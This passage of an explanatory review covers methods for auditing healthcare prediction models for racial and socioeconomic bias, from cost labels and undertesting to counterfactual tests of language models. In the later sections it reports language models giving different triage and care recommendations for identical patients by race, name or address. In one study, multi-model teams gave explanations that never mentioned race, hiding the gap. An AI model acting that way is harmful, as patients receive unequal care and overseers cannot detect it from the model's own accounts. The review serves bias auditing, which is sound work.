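Ou and colleagues conclude that socioeconomic status contributed most, followed by health status and insurance, but their estimates only partly support this. Health status contributed more than socioeconomic status to the gap between white and Hispanic people in both years, and so did insurance in 2009. The researchers may also have underestimated the contribution of socioeconomic status, because they equalised family poverty across groups before measuring any gap, as a proxy for conditions early in life. Poverty recorded in a survey of adults may have begun long after childhood,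 so equalising it could remove part of the pathway under study, the same problem as with the Australian postcodes.

The results also depend on an assumed causal order that these data cannot confirm: socioeconomic status, insurance, behaviour, then health. Swapping behaviour and health changed the results little, but the researchers report no version in which poor health comes first and causes people to lose their jobs and insurance.

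Spending is hard to interpret as a measure of who is worse off. The health status figure for Hispanic people means that they would spend more if their recorded health resembled that of white people, who had more diagnosed disease. The researchers suggest better access to screening among white people as one possible explanation, so some of the apparent difference in health may reflect who gets diagnosed.

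### Prostate cancer and fuller social adjustment

In some studies, a racial gap reverses once researchers account for social conditions. *Evaluation of Social Determinants of Health and Prostate Cancer Outcomes* (Vince, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) combined 47 US studies of 1,019,908 Black and white men with prostate cancer. The researchers scored each study on how well it accounted for social conditions, then compared hazard ratios, the rate at which Black men died of the cancer relative to white men. Among the 25 studies with this outcome, the ratio was 1.29 in the five with low scores, 1.09 in the 15 with intermediate scores and 0.86 in the five with high scores. All three differed significantly from 1.

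The comparison can't establish that social conditions explain the whole gap, or that Black men would otherwise have an advantage, because it is between different studies of different men. Vince and colleagues describe the association as not causal. They also scored studies higher for adjusting for age, other illnesses and the extent of the cancer, and for giving all patients standardised treatment. Only 15 of the 47 studies adjusted for income, and only six for insurance. High-scoring studies may also have enrolled different kinds of patients from the rest. Men in a clinical trial, for example, receive similar treatment, but they also had to reach a hospital that runs trials and be well enough to take part.

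The extent of the cancer may also be a mediator. If poor access to care delays diagnosis, Black men's tumours will be more advanced when doctors find them, and comparing men at the same stage removes that harm from the gap. *The impact of race on survival in metastatic prostate cancer* reviewed 54 studies of men whose cancer had already spread, and most of the studies found similar survival for Black and white patients. There could still be a large racial gap in how many men reach this stage.

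*Individual income and race-associated differences in prostate cancer mortality* (Zhu, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test because it adds adjustment variables step by step in the same registry of 82,852 Ohio men. Black men had 1.45 times the risk of dying of prostate cancer after adjustment for age and year of diagnosis. The ratio fell to 1.16 after further adjustment for the cancer's stage and severity, and to 1.10 after adding insurance, neighbourhood deprivation and the estimated price of each man's own home.

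Zhu and colleagues conclude that Black men were not at increased risk after full adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from 0.98 to 1.24, so the data are also compatible with a risk up to 24% higher. Social conditions seem to add little partly because the researchers adjusted for them last, after stage at diagnosis had already accounted for any effect of late detection. When they adjusted only for social conditions and year of diagnosis, the ratio was 1.03, although that comparison also left out age, and the Black men were about two years younger.

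Home prices were missing for 46% of Black men and 30% of white men, and the available prices were from 2022, up to 18 years after diagnosis. If many of the men without a price were renters, the measure was weakest for the poorer men whose circumstances it was meant to capture.

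## Testing labels, records and model inputs for the cause

Adjusting for income or disease stage can show where a gap is concentrated, but it doesn't check the hospital's data or model for faults. If the recorded outcome is wrong more often for one group, every comparison that relies on it will be wrong too. An auditor can look for such faults by changing only one suspected part of the model or its data and measuring the gap again.

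| Suspected cause | Test | Sign that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Retrain the same model on a more direct measure of what matters | The gap changes, although the patients and inputs are the same |
| Undertesting | Test a random sample of the untested patients in each group | One group has more undetected disease |
| Incomplete records | Delete entries from the fuller records until both groups lack the same share | The model's errors become similar in the two groups |
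| Faulty measurement | Replace the device's readings with a more accurate measurement | The device errs more in one group, and the gap shrinks after the replacement |
| Missing inputs | Add the information and refit the model | Patients with the same score now have the same risk in every group |

### Spending as a label for illness

The best-known test of a label concerns a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as more nursing and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital between 2013 and 2015. At the cutoff for automatic selection, the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients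 had to be sicker to qualify.

The algorithm didn't use race. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and it did this about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. An auditor who checked calibration against cost, the algorithm's label, would have found almost nothing wrong. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill they were.

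Obermeyer and colleagues tested the label directly by training three new models on the same patients and inputs, changing only what each model predicted. They then looked at the highest-scoring 3% of the patients they had kept out of training.

| Label | Black patients' share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
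| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled Black patients' share of the top group. Nothing else differed between the two models, so this is strong evidence that the label caused much of the gap. The new model was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding those with high costs, so whether it is an improvement depends on the programme's purpose.

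The larger change given in the paper's abstract, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation rather than from the new label, and no model the researchers trained achieved it. In the simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff.

The hospital's doctors corrected little of the problem. They could consider anyone in the top 45% of scores for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking the patients with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

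The experiment doesn't establish why Black patients cost less at the same level of illness. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage can't be the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty can keep insured people from getting care, for instance if they have no transport or can't leave work, and that racism can affect how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust their doctors. An auditor with social data could compare costs between richer and poorer patients of the same race and with the same illnesses. If only poorer patients cost less than their illnesses would predict, barriers such as transport would be the more likely explanation. The hospital would need to replace the label in either case, but it would also learn how to address the missing care.

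These results are for an algorithm from more than a decade ago. Its manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Later researchers have used the same case to develop tests that need less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents AEquity, a measure of how easily a model can learn a label in each group. The researchers compared the same three labels using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, with equal numbers of Black and white patients. They conclude that a sample of this size is enough to identify the least biased label. A hospital could therefore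 check its choice of label before building a full model, though AEquity can rank only the labels the hospital has collected.

### Patients' pain as a label for knee damage

The label can also be a doctor's judgement. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Many researchers attributed the extra pain to causes outside the knee, such as stress, but the grade may instead miss some of the damage.

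In 2021, researchers tested this by training a neural network on X-rays to predict patients' reported pain, with the radiologists' grades in a secondary role. They used data from 4,172 Americans who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it, and kept 1,295 for testing. On a 100-point scale, Black patients reported pain 10.6 points worse than that of other patients, nearly all of whom were white.

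| Compared with patients who have | Racial gap in pain | Share of the gap accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Any degree of damage | 10.6 points | – |
| The same radiologist's grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| The same score from the network | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network's score also accounted for more of the pain gap by income (32%, against 16% for the grade) and by education (30% against 8%). The X-ray was the network's only input, so stress or a hard job could have affected the score only through traces in the image. This suggests that radiologists' grades miss a source of pain in the knees of Black and poorer patients. A model trained to reproduce the grades would miss it too, and would look accurate in an audit that used the grades as the truth.

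The network might have recognised Black patients' knees and simply predicted more pain for them. It predicted pain better than the grade did even within racial groups, but it could also have been using race. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn a link between race and pain. It still reduced the racial gap by about a fifth, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets of patients reduced the gap 4.9 times as much as the grade did. The extra reduction could come from learning about kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients, or partly from recognising race.

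More than half of the gap remained, and the researchers couldn't tell which features of the knee the network used. In a simulation that used the network's score instead of the grade to decide whom to consider for a knee replacement, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. The study did not follow anyone through surgery, so it doesn't show whether these patients would benefit.

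### Patients nobody tested

The number of chronic conditions is a better label than cost, but it still counts only the conditions that someone diagnosed. Many labels have this problem. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) notes that sepsis models often take their labels from laboratory results, so an untested patient counts as not having sepsis. If doctors test one group less often than another group with the same risk, the data will label more of its cases as healthy. The paper cites lower rates of colon cancer screening among Black patients and bias in how doctors investigate women's heart symptoms. It also describes a possible feedback loop, in which a model trained on these labels gives the undertested group lower scores, and doctors who trust the scores test that group even less.

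An ordinary audit can miss this. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have sepsis. Doctors test 600 patients in group A and find 180 cases, and test 400 in group B and find 120. A model flags 120 of the recorded cases in A and 80 in B, and none of the cases that doctors missed.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 200 |
| Recorded cases | 180 | 120 |
| Cases flagged | 120 | 80 |
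| Apparent false-negative rate | 60 of 180 = 33% | 40 of 120 = 33% |
| True false-negative rate | 80 of 200 = 40% | 120 of 200 = 60% |
| Undetected cases among untested patients | 20 of 400 = 5% | 80 of 600 = 13% |

The last row suggests the most direct test, which is to run the laboratory test on a random sample of the patients whom doctors would normally leave untested. With about 185 such patients in each group, an auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 5% and 13%. The testing costs money and requires patients' consent, and for a fast-moving disease like sepsis it has to happen during the visit.

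With existing records, the auditor can compare how often doctors tested patients who had the same symptoms and vital signs. A lower rate in one group is a warning sign, but doctors may have seen something that they didn't write down. Comparing only the patients with a test result can introduce selection bias, because doctors chose whom to test. In the example, 30% of tested patients in both groups have sepsis, so this comparison would not reveal a problem.

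A recorded diagnosis can be an incomplete label, as it is for asthma. In earlier work at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, billing codes identified only 31% of children who met the criteria for asthma, while software that searched their notes for the same criteria identified 81%. A model trained on the codes would learn to classify most of the children they missed as healthy. It is less clear whether this affects poor children more. In a later study at the clinic, among children who met the criteria, 7 of 71 from the poorest quarter of homes (10%) had no diagnosis, compared with 19 of 233 others (8%). These shares are too close for samples of this size to reveal a difference.

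### Incomplete records

The same asthma study is often cited for the idea that models fail poorer patients because their records contain less. The researchers audited two models that predict whether a child's asthma will flare up within a year. They measured socioeconomic status by the value and size of the family's home, and compared children in the lowest quarter with everyone else. For the simpler model, the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates was 0.53 in the lowest quarter and 0.39 among the others, a ratio of 1.35. Guessing gives an average of 0.5, so the model did no better than guessing for the poorest children. The ratio for the second model was 1.25.

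Poorer children's records also had more gaps. In the training data, 41% of poorer children and 24% of better-off children had records that didn't state how severe their asthma was, and these are the figures Razzano gives for missing records. In the test data, the shares were 53% and 25%.

The study found larger errors and less complete records in the same group, and the researchers call the records a possible mechanism. But the gaps they measured can't have directly caused the simpler model's errors, because they were in items the model didn't use: severity and six others, such as exposure to smoke. The model's five inputs were earlier flare-ups, symptoms, hospital visits and two kinds of medication. The gaps may still be a sign that these inputs were less reliable too.

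An auditor could have checked this with a deletion test. Severity was missing for 25% of the better-off children in the test data. Deleting it for a random 37% of the rest would raise that to 53%, the same as among the poorest. If the model then made as many errors for the better-off children as for the poorest, missing severity could explain the gap. The simpler model's predictions wouldn't change at all, so the auditor would know to look for another cause. Random deletion is only an approximation, because records tend to be missing the most data for patients who rarely see a doctor, and those patients may differ in other ways.

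The test data also included only 15 children in the lowest quarter, eight of whom had a flare-up. The simpler model missed five of those eight, compared with about 12 of 29 among the other children, a difference of 21 percentage points (95% interval about −17 to 59). The comparison with race is also uncertain because the researchers state that the socioeconomic gap was larger than the racial one in both models, but in their table the second model's racial ratio (1.48) is larger than its socioeconomic ratio (1.25).

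If incomplete records turn out to matter, social data can help explain how they arise. The researchers report that 68% of families in the poorest quarter could use the clinic's online portal, compared with 92% in the richest. At the end of a clinical trial, the clinic had results from an asthma control questionnaire for 99% of children with portal access and 77% of those without. If those rates held at every income level, about 92% of children in the poorest quarter and 97% in the richest would have results. Portal access would then account for a gap of 5 points in the records, far smaller than the gap in recorded severity.

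### Devices that misread some patients

A complete record can still contain wrong measurements. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, are the standard example. Roy and colleagues summarise a 2020 study by Sjoding and colleagues that compared oximeter readings with measurements from arterial blood. Acceptable oximeter readings (92% or more) with dangerously low arterial oxygen levels (below 88%) were three times as frequent in Black patients as in white patients. The usual explanation is that melanin absorbs some of the light and makes the reading too high. Race is only a rough guide to skin colour, so measuring skin tone directly would test this explanation more precisely.

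After comparing the two measurements, the auditor can rerun the prediction model with the blood measurements in place of the oximeter readings and see how much the gap in missed cases shrinks. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white patients have dangerously low oxygen, and that the oximeter reads normal for 15 of the Black patients and 5 of the white patients. A model that relies on the oximeter misses all 20 of these patients and 10% of those with correct readings, for a total of 23.5% of the Black patients and 14.5% of the white patients. If the blood measurements lower the miss rate to 10% in both groups, the oximeter accounts for the whole 9-point gap. If the gap fell only to 7 points, most of it would have another cause.

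If the hospital also uses the oximeter to decide who had low oxygen, patients with false normal readings are not counted as cases. The model then misses 8.5 of the remaining 85 Black patients and 9.5 of the remaining 95 white patients, which is 10% in both groups, so the audit no longer shows a gap. An auditor should check whether any device supplies both the model's inputs and its label.

Hospitals don't take arterial blood from everyone. Patients who have both measurements are usually those a doctor was already worried about, and the device's error may be different in healthier people.

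### Models with and without social data

An auditor who suspects that a model lacks social information can fit the model to the same patients with and without that information. In the first section's example of unstable housing, adding housing to the model would correct its predictions and remove the racial difference. If Black and white patients with the same score still had different risks, the auditor would need to look for another missing input or an uneven label.

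Studies on real patients have so far found little benefit from adding social data. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, area-level social data barely changed how well intensive care models ranked patients. Yeh and colleagues had more detailed data in their heart failure study, including social information that software extracted from each patient's notes. They fitted models with three sets of inputs to predict readmission or death within six months. The table gives the AUC of their logistic regression models.

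| Inputs | Hearts that pump a normal share of their blood | Hearts that pump a reduced share |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical data | 0.586 | 0.637 |
| With social details from notes | 0.581 | 0.649 |
| With county data as well | 0.603 | 0.641 |

Adding details from the notes made the model slightly worse for the first type of heart failure and slightly better for the second, while adding the county data had the opposite effects. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the two types need different kinds of social information, but random variation could produce much the same pattern. They tested the models on a fifth of their patients, including about 280 with the first type. If a quarter of those patients with the first type had the outcome, each AUC for that type would have a margin of error of about ±0.08. The margin for the difference between two models tested on the same patients would be smaller, but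 probably not small enough to make a change of 0.017 convincing. The researchers did not estimate confidence intervals, and they describe the improvement as modest.

The study also does not show whether missing social data caused the racial gaps. Yeh and colleagues compared overall performance with and without social data, but their main results compare racial gaps before and after statistical corrections for fairness. To test whether the missing data caused the gaps, they would have needed the racial gap for each row of the table.

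Yeh and colleagues found that financial constraint was among the three most important predictors in both types. Their measure of importance, SHAP, divides each prediction among the model's inputs, so a high rank means that the scores depend heavily on that input. It doesn't mean that giving patients money would keep them out of hospital. They also ran an algorithm that draws a causal diagram from correlations in the data, and it connected financial constraint to the outcome. They rightly present this result as exploratory. Kusner and Loftus (2020) explain in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that many different causal models can produce the same data, so researchers also need experiments and expert knowledge to choose between them.

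When an auditor runs this test, a second comparison helps to separate the effect of the social information from side effects of refitting. The auditor can shuffle the social data among patients, so that each patient gets someone else's housing and income, and refit the model. The new version has just as many inputs, but the shuffled ones contain no information about the patient, so any improvement that still appears must come from something else, such as a change in the model's settings. It also helps to flag the same share of patients in every version, because lowering all the scores would reduce false positives whether or not the new inputs were useful.

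Adding inputs can also make a model worse at finding people who need help if the label is wrong. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one has no car and therefore sees doctors less often and costs less. If a model predicts cost, adding car ownership will make its predictions more accurate and give the patient without a car a lower score. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs matters when the label is biased, using the case that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. An auditor should therefore test the label before testing for missing inputs.

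### KAISEN's automatic diagnosis

Because running these tests one by one takes time, an auditor might prefer software that identifies the cause. Roy and colleagues built such a diagnostic into KAISEN, their audit pipeline, tested it on simulated patients, and then deliberately violated its assumptions. The diagnostic distinguishes between two causes. In a model-driven gap, the model relies on clinical measurements that are misleadingly high for disadvantaged patients. In a label-driven gap, the recorded outcomes are wrong for about 40% of uninsured patients, compared with about 4% normally.

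The diagnostic takes four steps:

1. Replace the suspect measurements of the disadvantaged group with values typical of the reference group, and record how much the predicted risks change on average.
2. Calculate the average distance between predicted risk and recorded outcome (0 or 1) in the disadvantaged group, and subtract the average for everyone else.
3. Repeat both steps on a matched control, a simulated population with the same disease but no added fault, and subtract the results.
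4. If both differences are close to zero, report no material disparity. Otherwise, report a model-driven gap if the first difference is at least as large as the second, allowing for a fixed margin, and a label-driven gap if it isn't.

For diabetes, the two measures behaved as intended.

| Fault added | Change in predicted risk (step 1) | Extra disagreement with outcomes (step 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.282 | 0.104 |
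| Misleading measurements | 0.398 | 0.112 |
| Wrong labels | 0.262 | 0.187 |

Roy and colleagues tested the diagnostic on 16 diseases, with three simulated cohorts of each and three settings (no fault, misleading measurements or wrong labels). It was correct in all 144 runs. But they had added at most one fault per run and told the software which measurements to examine. They then removed these advantages one at a time, with 48 runs for each.

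| Situation | Reported as model-driven | Reported as label-driven | Reported as no material disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both faults present | 21 | 27 | 0 |
| Misleading measurements, but the software examines the wrong columns | 0 | 12 | 36 |

When both faults were present, the software always detected a problem but could report only one cause. The cause it reported depended on which fault was stronger in that simulated cohort. A hospital that acted on the result would fix either its labels or its model and leave the other fault in place.

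The software did worse with the wrong columns, finding none of the 48 model-driven gaps. In 36 runs it gave the same report as it would for a model with no fault. In the other 12 it attributed the gap to the labels, which would lead a hospital to check its record-keeping when the fault was in the model. Roy and colleagues stress that nothing in the output warns the user that this has happened.

### Applying the tests to real patients

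Roy and colleagues could count these mistakes because they had created the faults themselves. An auditor with hospital data doesn't know which faults are present and has no matched control. In the diabetes simulation, the first measure was 0.282 even when there was no fault, because clinical measurements legitimately affect risk. Without a control, an auditor who got 0.398 from real patients could not know that 0.282 was normal.

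The second measure has a similar problem. If a patient's true risk is *p* and the model predicts it perfectly, the average distance between the prediction and the outcome is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

The average gap between a correct predicted risk and the recorded label is 0.18 for patients with a 10% risk and 0.32 for patients with a 20% risk. A sicker group will therefore appear to have worse labels even if every record is correct. Undertesting has the opposite effect. If a group's true risk is 20% but doctors find only half of its cases, its recorded rate is 10%. A model that fits those records will differ from them by only 0.18 on average, so the group with the missing cases will appear to have cleaner labels. KAISEN's simulated errors were random label changes, which are easier to detect than cases that consistently go unrecorded.

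Roy and colleagues recommend choosing the suspect columns before the audit, justifying them from clinical knowledge and publishing them with the result. They also advise treating the diagnosis as a ranking of possible causes to investigate further, not as enough reason to change a model. Both recommendations also apply to the tests in this section, since deleting the wrong field or replacing the wrong device will also reveal nothing.

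Auditors don't know all the errors in a hospital's data, but they can partly make up for this by adding an error of known size to a copy and running the test on it. For instance, an auditor could change 20% of the recorded readmissions among Medicaid patients to "not readmitted", retrain the model and see whether the test for wrong labels detects the change. If it doesn't, its failure to find a fault in the real data is little evidence that the data are sound. If it does, the result is reassuring only about that kind of error, and auditors can't use this method to check for kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

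When two causes seem likely, it helps to correct each one separately and then both together. Suppose a model's false-negative rate is 12 points higher for Black patients than for white patients. The gap falls to 7 points with corrected labels, to 9 with completed records, and to 2 with both. Separately, the corrections remove 5 and 3 points, but together they remove 10, so 2 points disappear only when the hospital makes both. If auditors had to choose one cause, they would choose the labels, and correcting those alone would leave more than half of the gap.

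## Changing race or social details in otherwise identical cases

If a language model triages patients or gives advice from written descriptions, an auditor can test how its answers change with a patient's race or social conditions. The auditor keeps the symptoms, vital signs and test results fixed, changes only the words for race, housing, income or insurance, and compares the model's answers. Hospital records don't allow this comparison, because no two real patients differ in only one of these ways.

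### Four versions of one case

In a fully crossed design, the auditor writes a version of each case for every combination of race and social condition. Two races and two housing situations make four versions. Suppose a model reads 1,000 emergency cases in all four versions and rates these shares as urgent:

| | Has housing | Unhoused |
|---|---|---|
| White | 20% | 30% |
| Black | 24% | 44% |

Changing "white" to "Black" raises the share rated urgent by 4 points for patients with housing and by 14 points for unhoused patients. The difference between these two race effects, 14 − 4 = 10 points, is called the interaction. The housing effects, 20 points for Black patients and 10 for white patients, also differ by 10 points. An auditor who started from a white patient with housing and changed one detail at a time would find effects of 4 points for race and 10 for housing, and would expect the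 model to rate 34% of unhoused Black patients as urgent. The model actually rates 44% of them as urgent.

In real data, segregation can leave almost no people in some combinations of race and social conditions, as in the North Carolina counties that Messer and colleagues studied. An auditor who writes the cases can include equal numbers of each combination. It also helps to include versions that don't mention housing. If the racial gap in predictions is large in those versions but disappears when every version states the patient's housing, the model may have been using race as a proxy for housing.

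With equal numbers in each cell, detecting an interaction takes four times as many cases as detecting an average race effect of the same size, because the interaction's standard error is twice as large. Asking a model about the same case again is easy but doesn't replace new cases, since the model may respond to race in some illnesses and not in others.

### A name and an address

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Profile-associated financial and access-related framing in LLM-generated pediatric asthma referral plans*, asked seven commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for a referral plan for a five-year-old boy with asthma. The boy's name was Liam Miller or DeShawn Washington, and his address was in Palo Alto, a rich city in California, or Indianola, a small town in Mississippi. Each model wrote 20 plans for each of the four combinations, for a total of 560.

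| | Liam, Palo Alto | DeShawn, Palo Alto | Liam, Indianola | DeShawn, Indianola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms about cost or insurance, per 1,000 words | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Plans recommending a social worker or similar help | 28% | 46% | 71% | 78% |
| Plans mentioning travel or distance | 68% | 67% | 99% | 100% |

The address had a larger effect than the name on all three measures. The name made no difference to mentions of travel, which suggests that the models were responding to where the boy lived. But at the Palo Alto address, plans for DeShawn recommended a social worker much more often than plans for Liam. The models may have associated the name with poverty.

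Whether the name and address interact depends on the scale. The name DeShawn added 0.9 financial terms per 1,000 words in Palo Alto and 0.8 in Indianola, so there is almost no interaction on an absolute scale. On a relative scale, the increases were 47% and 17%, and the researchers' test of the ratio was just significant (*P* = .048). An auditor should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results.

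The experiment used only one case and one name for each race, so the results might not hold for other illnesses or names. The effect of the name was less certain when the researchers averaged each model's 20 answers instead of counting them separately.

### Thirty-two versions of 1,000 emergency cases

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds. Half the cases were real and half synthetic, according to AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*. *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, published by the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, reports that the models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations on triage, tests, treatment and mental health evaluation.

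UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models were much more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+, even without a clinical need. They also recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and advised no further testing more often for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that these patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple tests.

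"Unhoused" and "low-income" both describe poor patients, but the first led to more care and the second to less testing. An auditor who merged them into one measure of poverty could find no effect. The study also didn't test every combination of its attributes. That would take 48 versions of a case, even with only two options each for race, gender, sexuality and housing, and three for income.

### Teams of models

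Developers increasingly have several copies of a model discuss a case as a team, partly in the hope that the copies will correct each other's mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether discussion also removes the effect of a patient's race on the answers. They used 120 real emergency cases from Boston, five model families and four team layouts, which set whose answers each copy could read. Each team had five copies of one model. The copies answered separately, discussed the case for two rounds and passed their answers to a final step that chose the team's decision.

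The researchers ran each case with the patient described as white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, or with no race given, and measured urgency on the five-level Emergency Severity Index. In all 20 combinations of model and layout, the teams rated Black patients as more urgent on average than otherwise identical white patients. The table gives the average gap across the 20 combinations, calculated from the published results.

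| | Black patients rated more urgent by |
|---|---|
| Separate answers, before discussion | 0.044 levels |
| Team decision | 0.044 levels |
| Team decision, with an instruction to be fair at the final step | 0.045 levels |
| Team decision, with race words removed before the final step | 0.044 levels |
| Team decision, with every member told to correct its own bias | 0.071 levels |

A gap of 0.044 levels is equivalent to rating the Black version one level more urgent in about 4 of every 100 cases. Removing race words before the final step came too late, because the members had already seen the patient's race and chosen their triage levels. The models' explanations wouldn't have revealed the problem either. In one set of runs, the researchers examined 1,983 explanations from cases where the Black and white versions ended with different triage levels, and none mentioned race. They call this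 "disparity laundering", because each decision looks reasonable on its own and the gap appears only when someone compares the versions.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that each model has at least one layout that amplifies the gap, but the evidence for this is weaker. The separate answers come before any discussion, so the layout can't affect them. But Mistral's gap in separate answers still ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four layouts, purely by chance. Most of the changes the researchers attribute to discussion are smaller than this variation. The evidence for the gap's direction is much stronger. It favoured Black patients in 57 of 60 runs and was zero in the other three, although all the runs used the same 120 cases.

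The proposed repair gives each team member a different version of the patient. This reduced the gap between members who saw a Black patient and those who saw a white patient by 67% to 94% when all members could read each other's answers, but it was unreliable when each member could read only the previous one's answer. A hospital could also leave race out of every member's text, which removes the gap by design and had similar accuracy in the study.

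The experiment changed race or sex but not social conditions, so it can't show whether a team would treat a poor Black patient differently from a rich one. *When AI Decides Who Gets an Organ* describes a simulated liver transplant committee whose decisions could disadvantage patients by sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. Teams therefore don't always favour the groups that fare worse in real hospitals.

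### Studies that cross race with social conditions

Few studies measure the interaction between race and a social condition. At least five from 2026 varied both in the same patients, but of these only Liu and colleagues clearly report testing whether the two interact.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, studied a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They took 60 cases and varied race, sex, barriers to care such as lack of transport, and false reassurance from friends or family in every combination, which gave 960 responses. ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. This difference wasn't statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 8 points fewer such errors for Black patients to 14 points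 more. Barriers to care had no significant effect either. An interval for the interaction between race and barriers to care would be about twice as wide as the one for race, so this experiment could have detected only a very large interaction.

Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, had a version of GPT-5 choose which of two patients with equal clinical need should receive a scarce service. They estimated that the model would choose a Black patient over an otherwise identical white patient 66% of the time, and a high-status professional over an otherwise identical hourly worker only 31%. They crossed eight attributes but estimated only the separate effect of each, and they acknowledge that they didn't explore interactions.

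*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten versions of mostly older models on descriptions of patients with possible anorexia. When the description was ambiguous, the models diagnosed depression in 62% of Black patients and 25% of white patients, and in 46% of patients with low socioeconomic status and 40% with high status. The researchers crossed race with socioeconomic status, but the interaction they report is between race and gender.

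Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, asked GPT-4o to act as an insurance reviewer and approve one of two operations to rebuild a patient's tongue after cancer surgery. In their table, GPT-4o approved the more complex operation for 57% of Black and 24% of white patients of high socioeconomic status, a gap of 33 points, and for 44% and 39% of those of low status, a gap of 5 points. The interaction between race and status would be the difference between these gaps, 28 points, but it isn't reliable evidence because the table contradicts the text. According to the text, high-status Asian patients had the highest approval rate, but the table puts that rate at 40%.

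### Separating a response to race from noise

Language models can change their answers when nothing about the patient has changed, so an auditor needs to know how often a model answers differently when given the same text or a harmless rewording of it. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) added one detail at a time to 352 children's emergency cases. One of the models tested, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its triage level in 19% of cases when the added detail was that the child was Black and in 16% when it was that the child was white, so the 19% alone does not show a strong response to race.

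Some effects of race disappear under stricter comparisons. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) compared patients of four races and both sexes in 17 models, some in several configurations, either stating the patient's identity or implying it by name. In the larger of their two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. The choice of model and settings mattered far more: the same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on that choice. Opioid results were less certain than pain ratings, and the smaller study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 points. *Compared to What?* (2026) also judged race swaps in pain cases against a baseline of other changes to the text. Only one of its 12 tests was significant, and that was for GPT-2 Large,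 a much older model.

These findings may be compatible with the large racial gaps in other experiments, because the tasks differed. Race seems to matter more when the clinical facts leave the answer open. McCalla and colleagues found almost no variation when the symptoms clearly indicated anorexia. When Wu and colleagues added details of the tumour, GPT-4o approved the complex operation for at least 98% of patients at every combination of race and socioeconomic status. However, the researchers also stated in the new prompt that this operation was expected to give better results, which made the answer almost obvious. An audit needs both clear and ambiguous cases, ideally in the same proportions as at the hospital.

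### Social details that should change care

A changed answer is sometimes appropriate. A plan for a child who lives hours from a specialist should mention travel, and a doctor might reasonably keep an unhoused patient in hospital when a similar patient with housing could recover at home. Whether a detail is relevant depends on the decision. Insurance may affect which drug a patient can afford, but it shouldn't affect how soon a nurse sees someone with chest pain.

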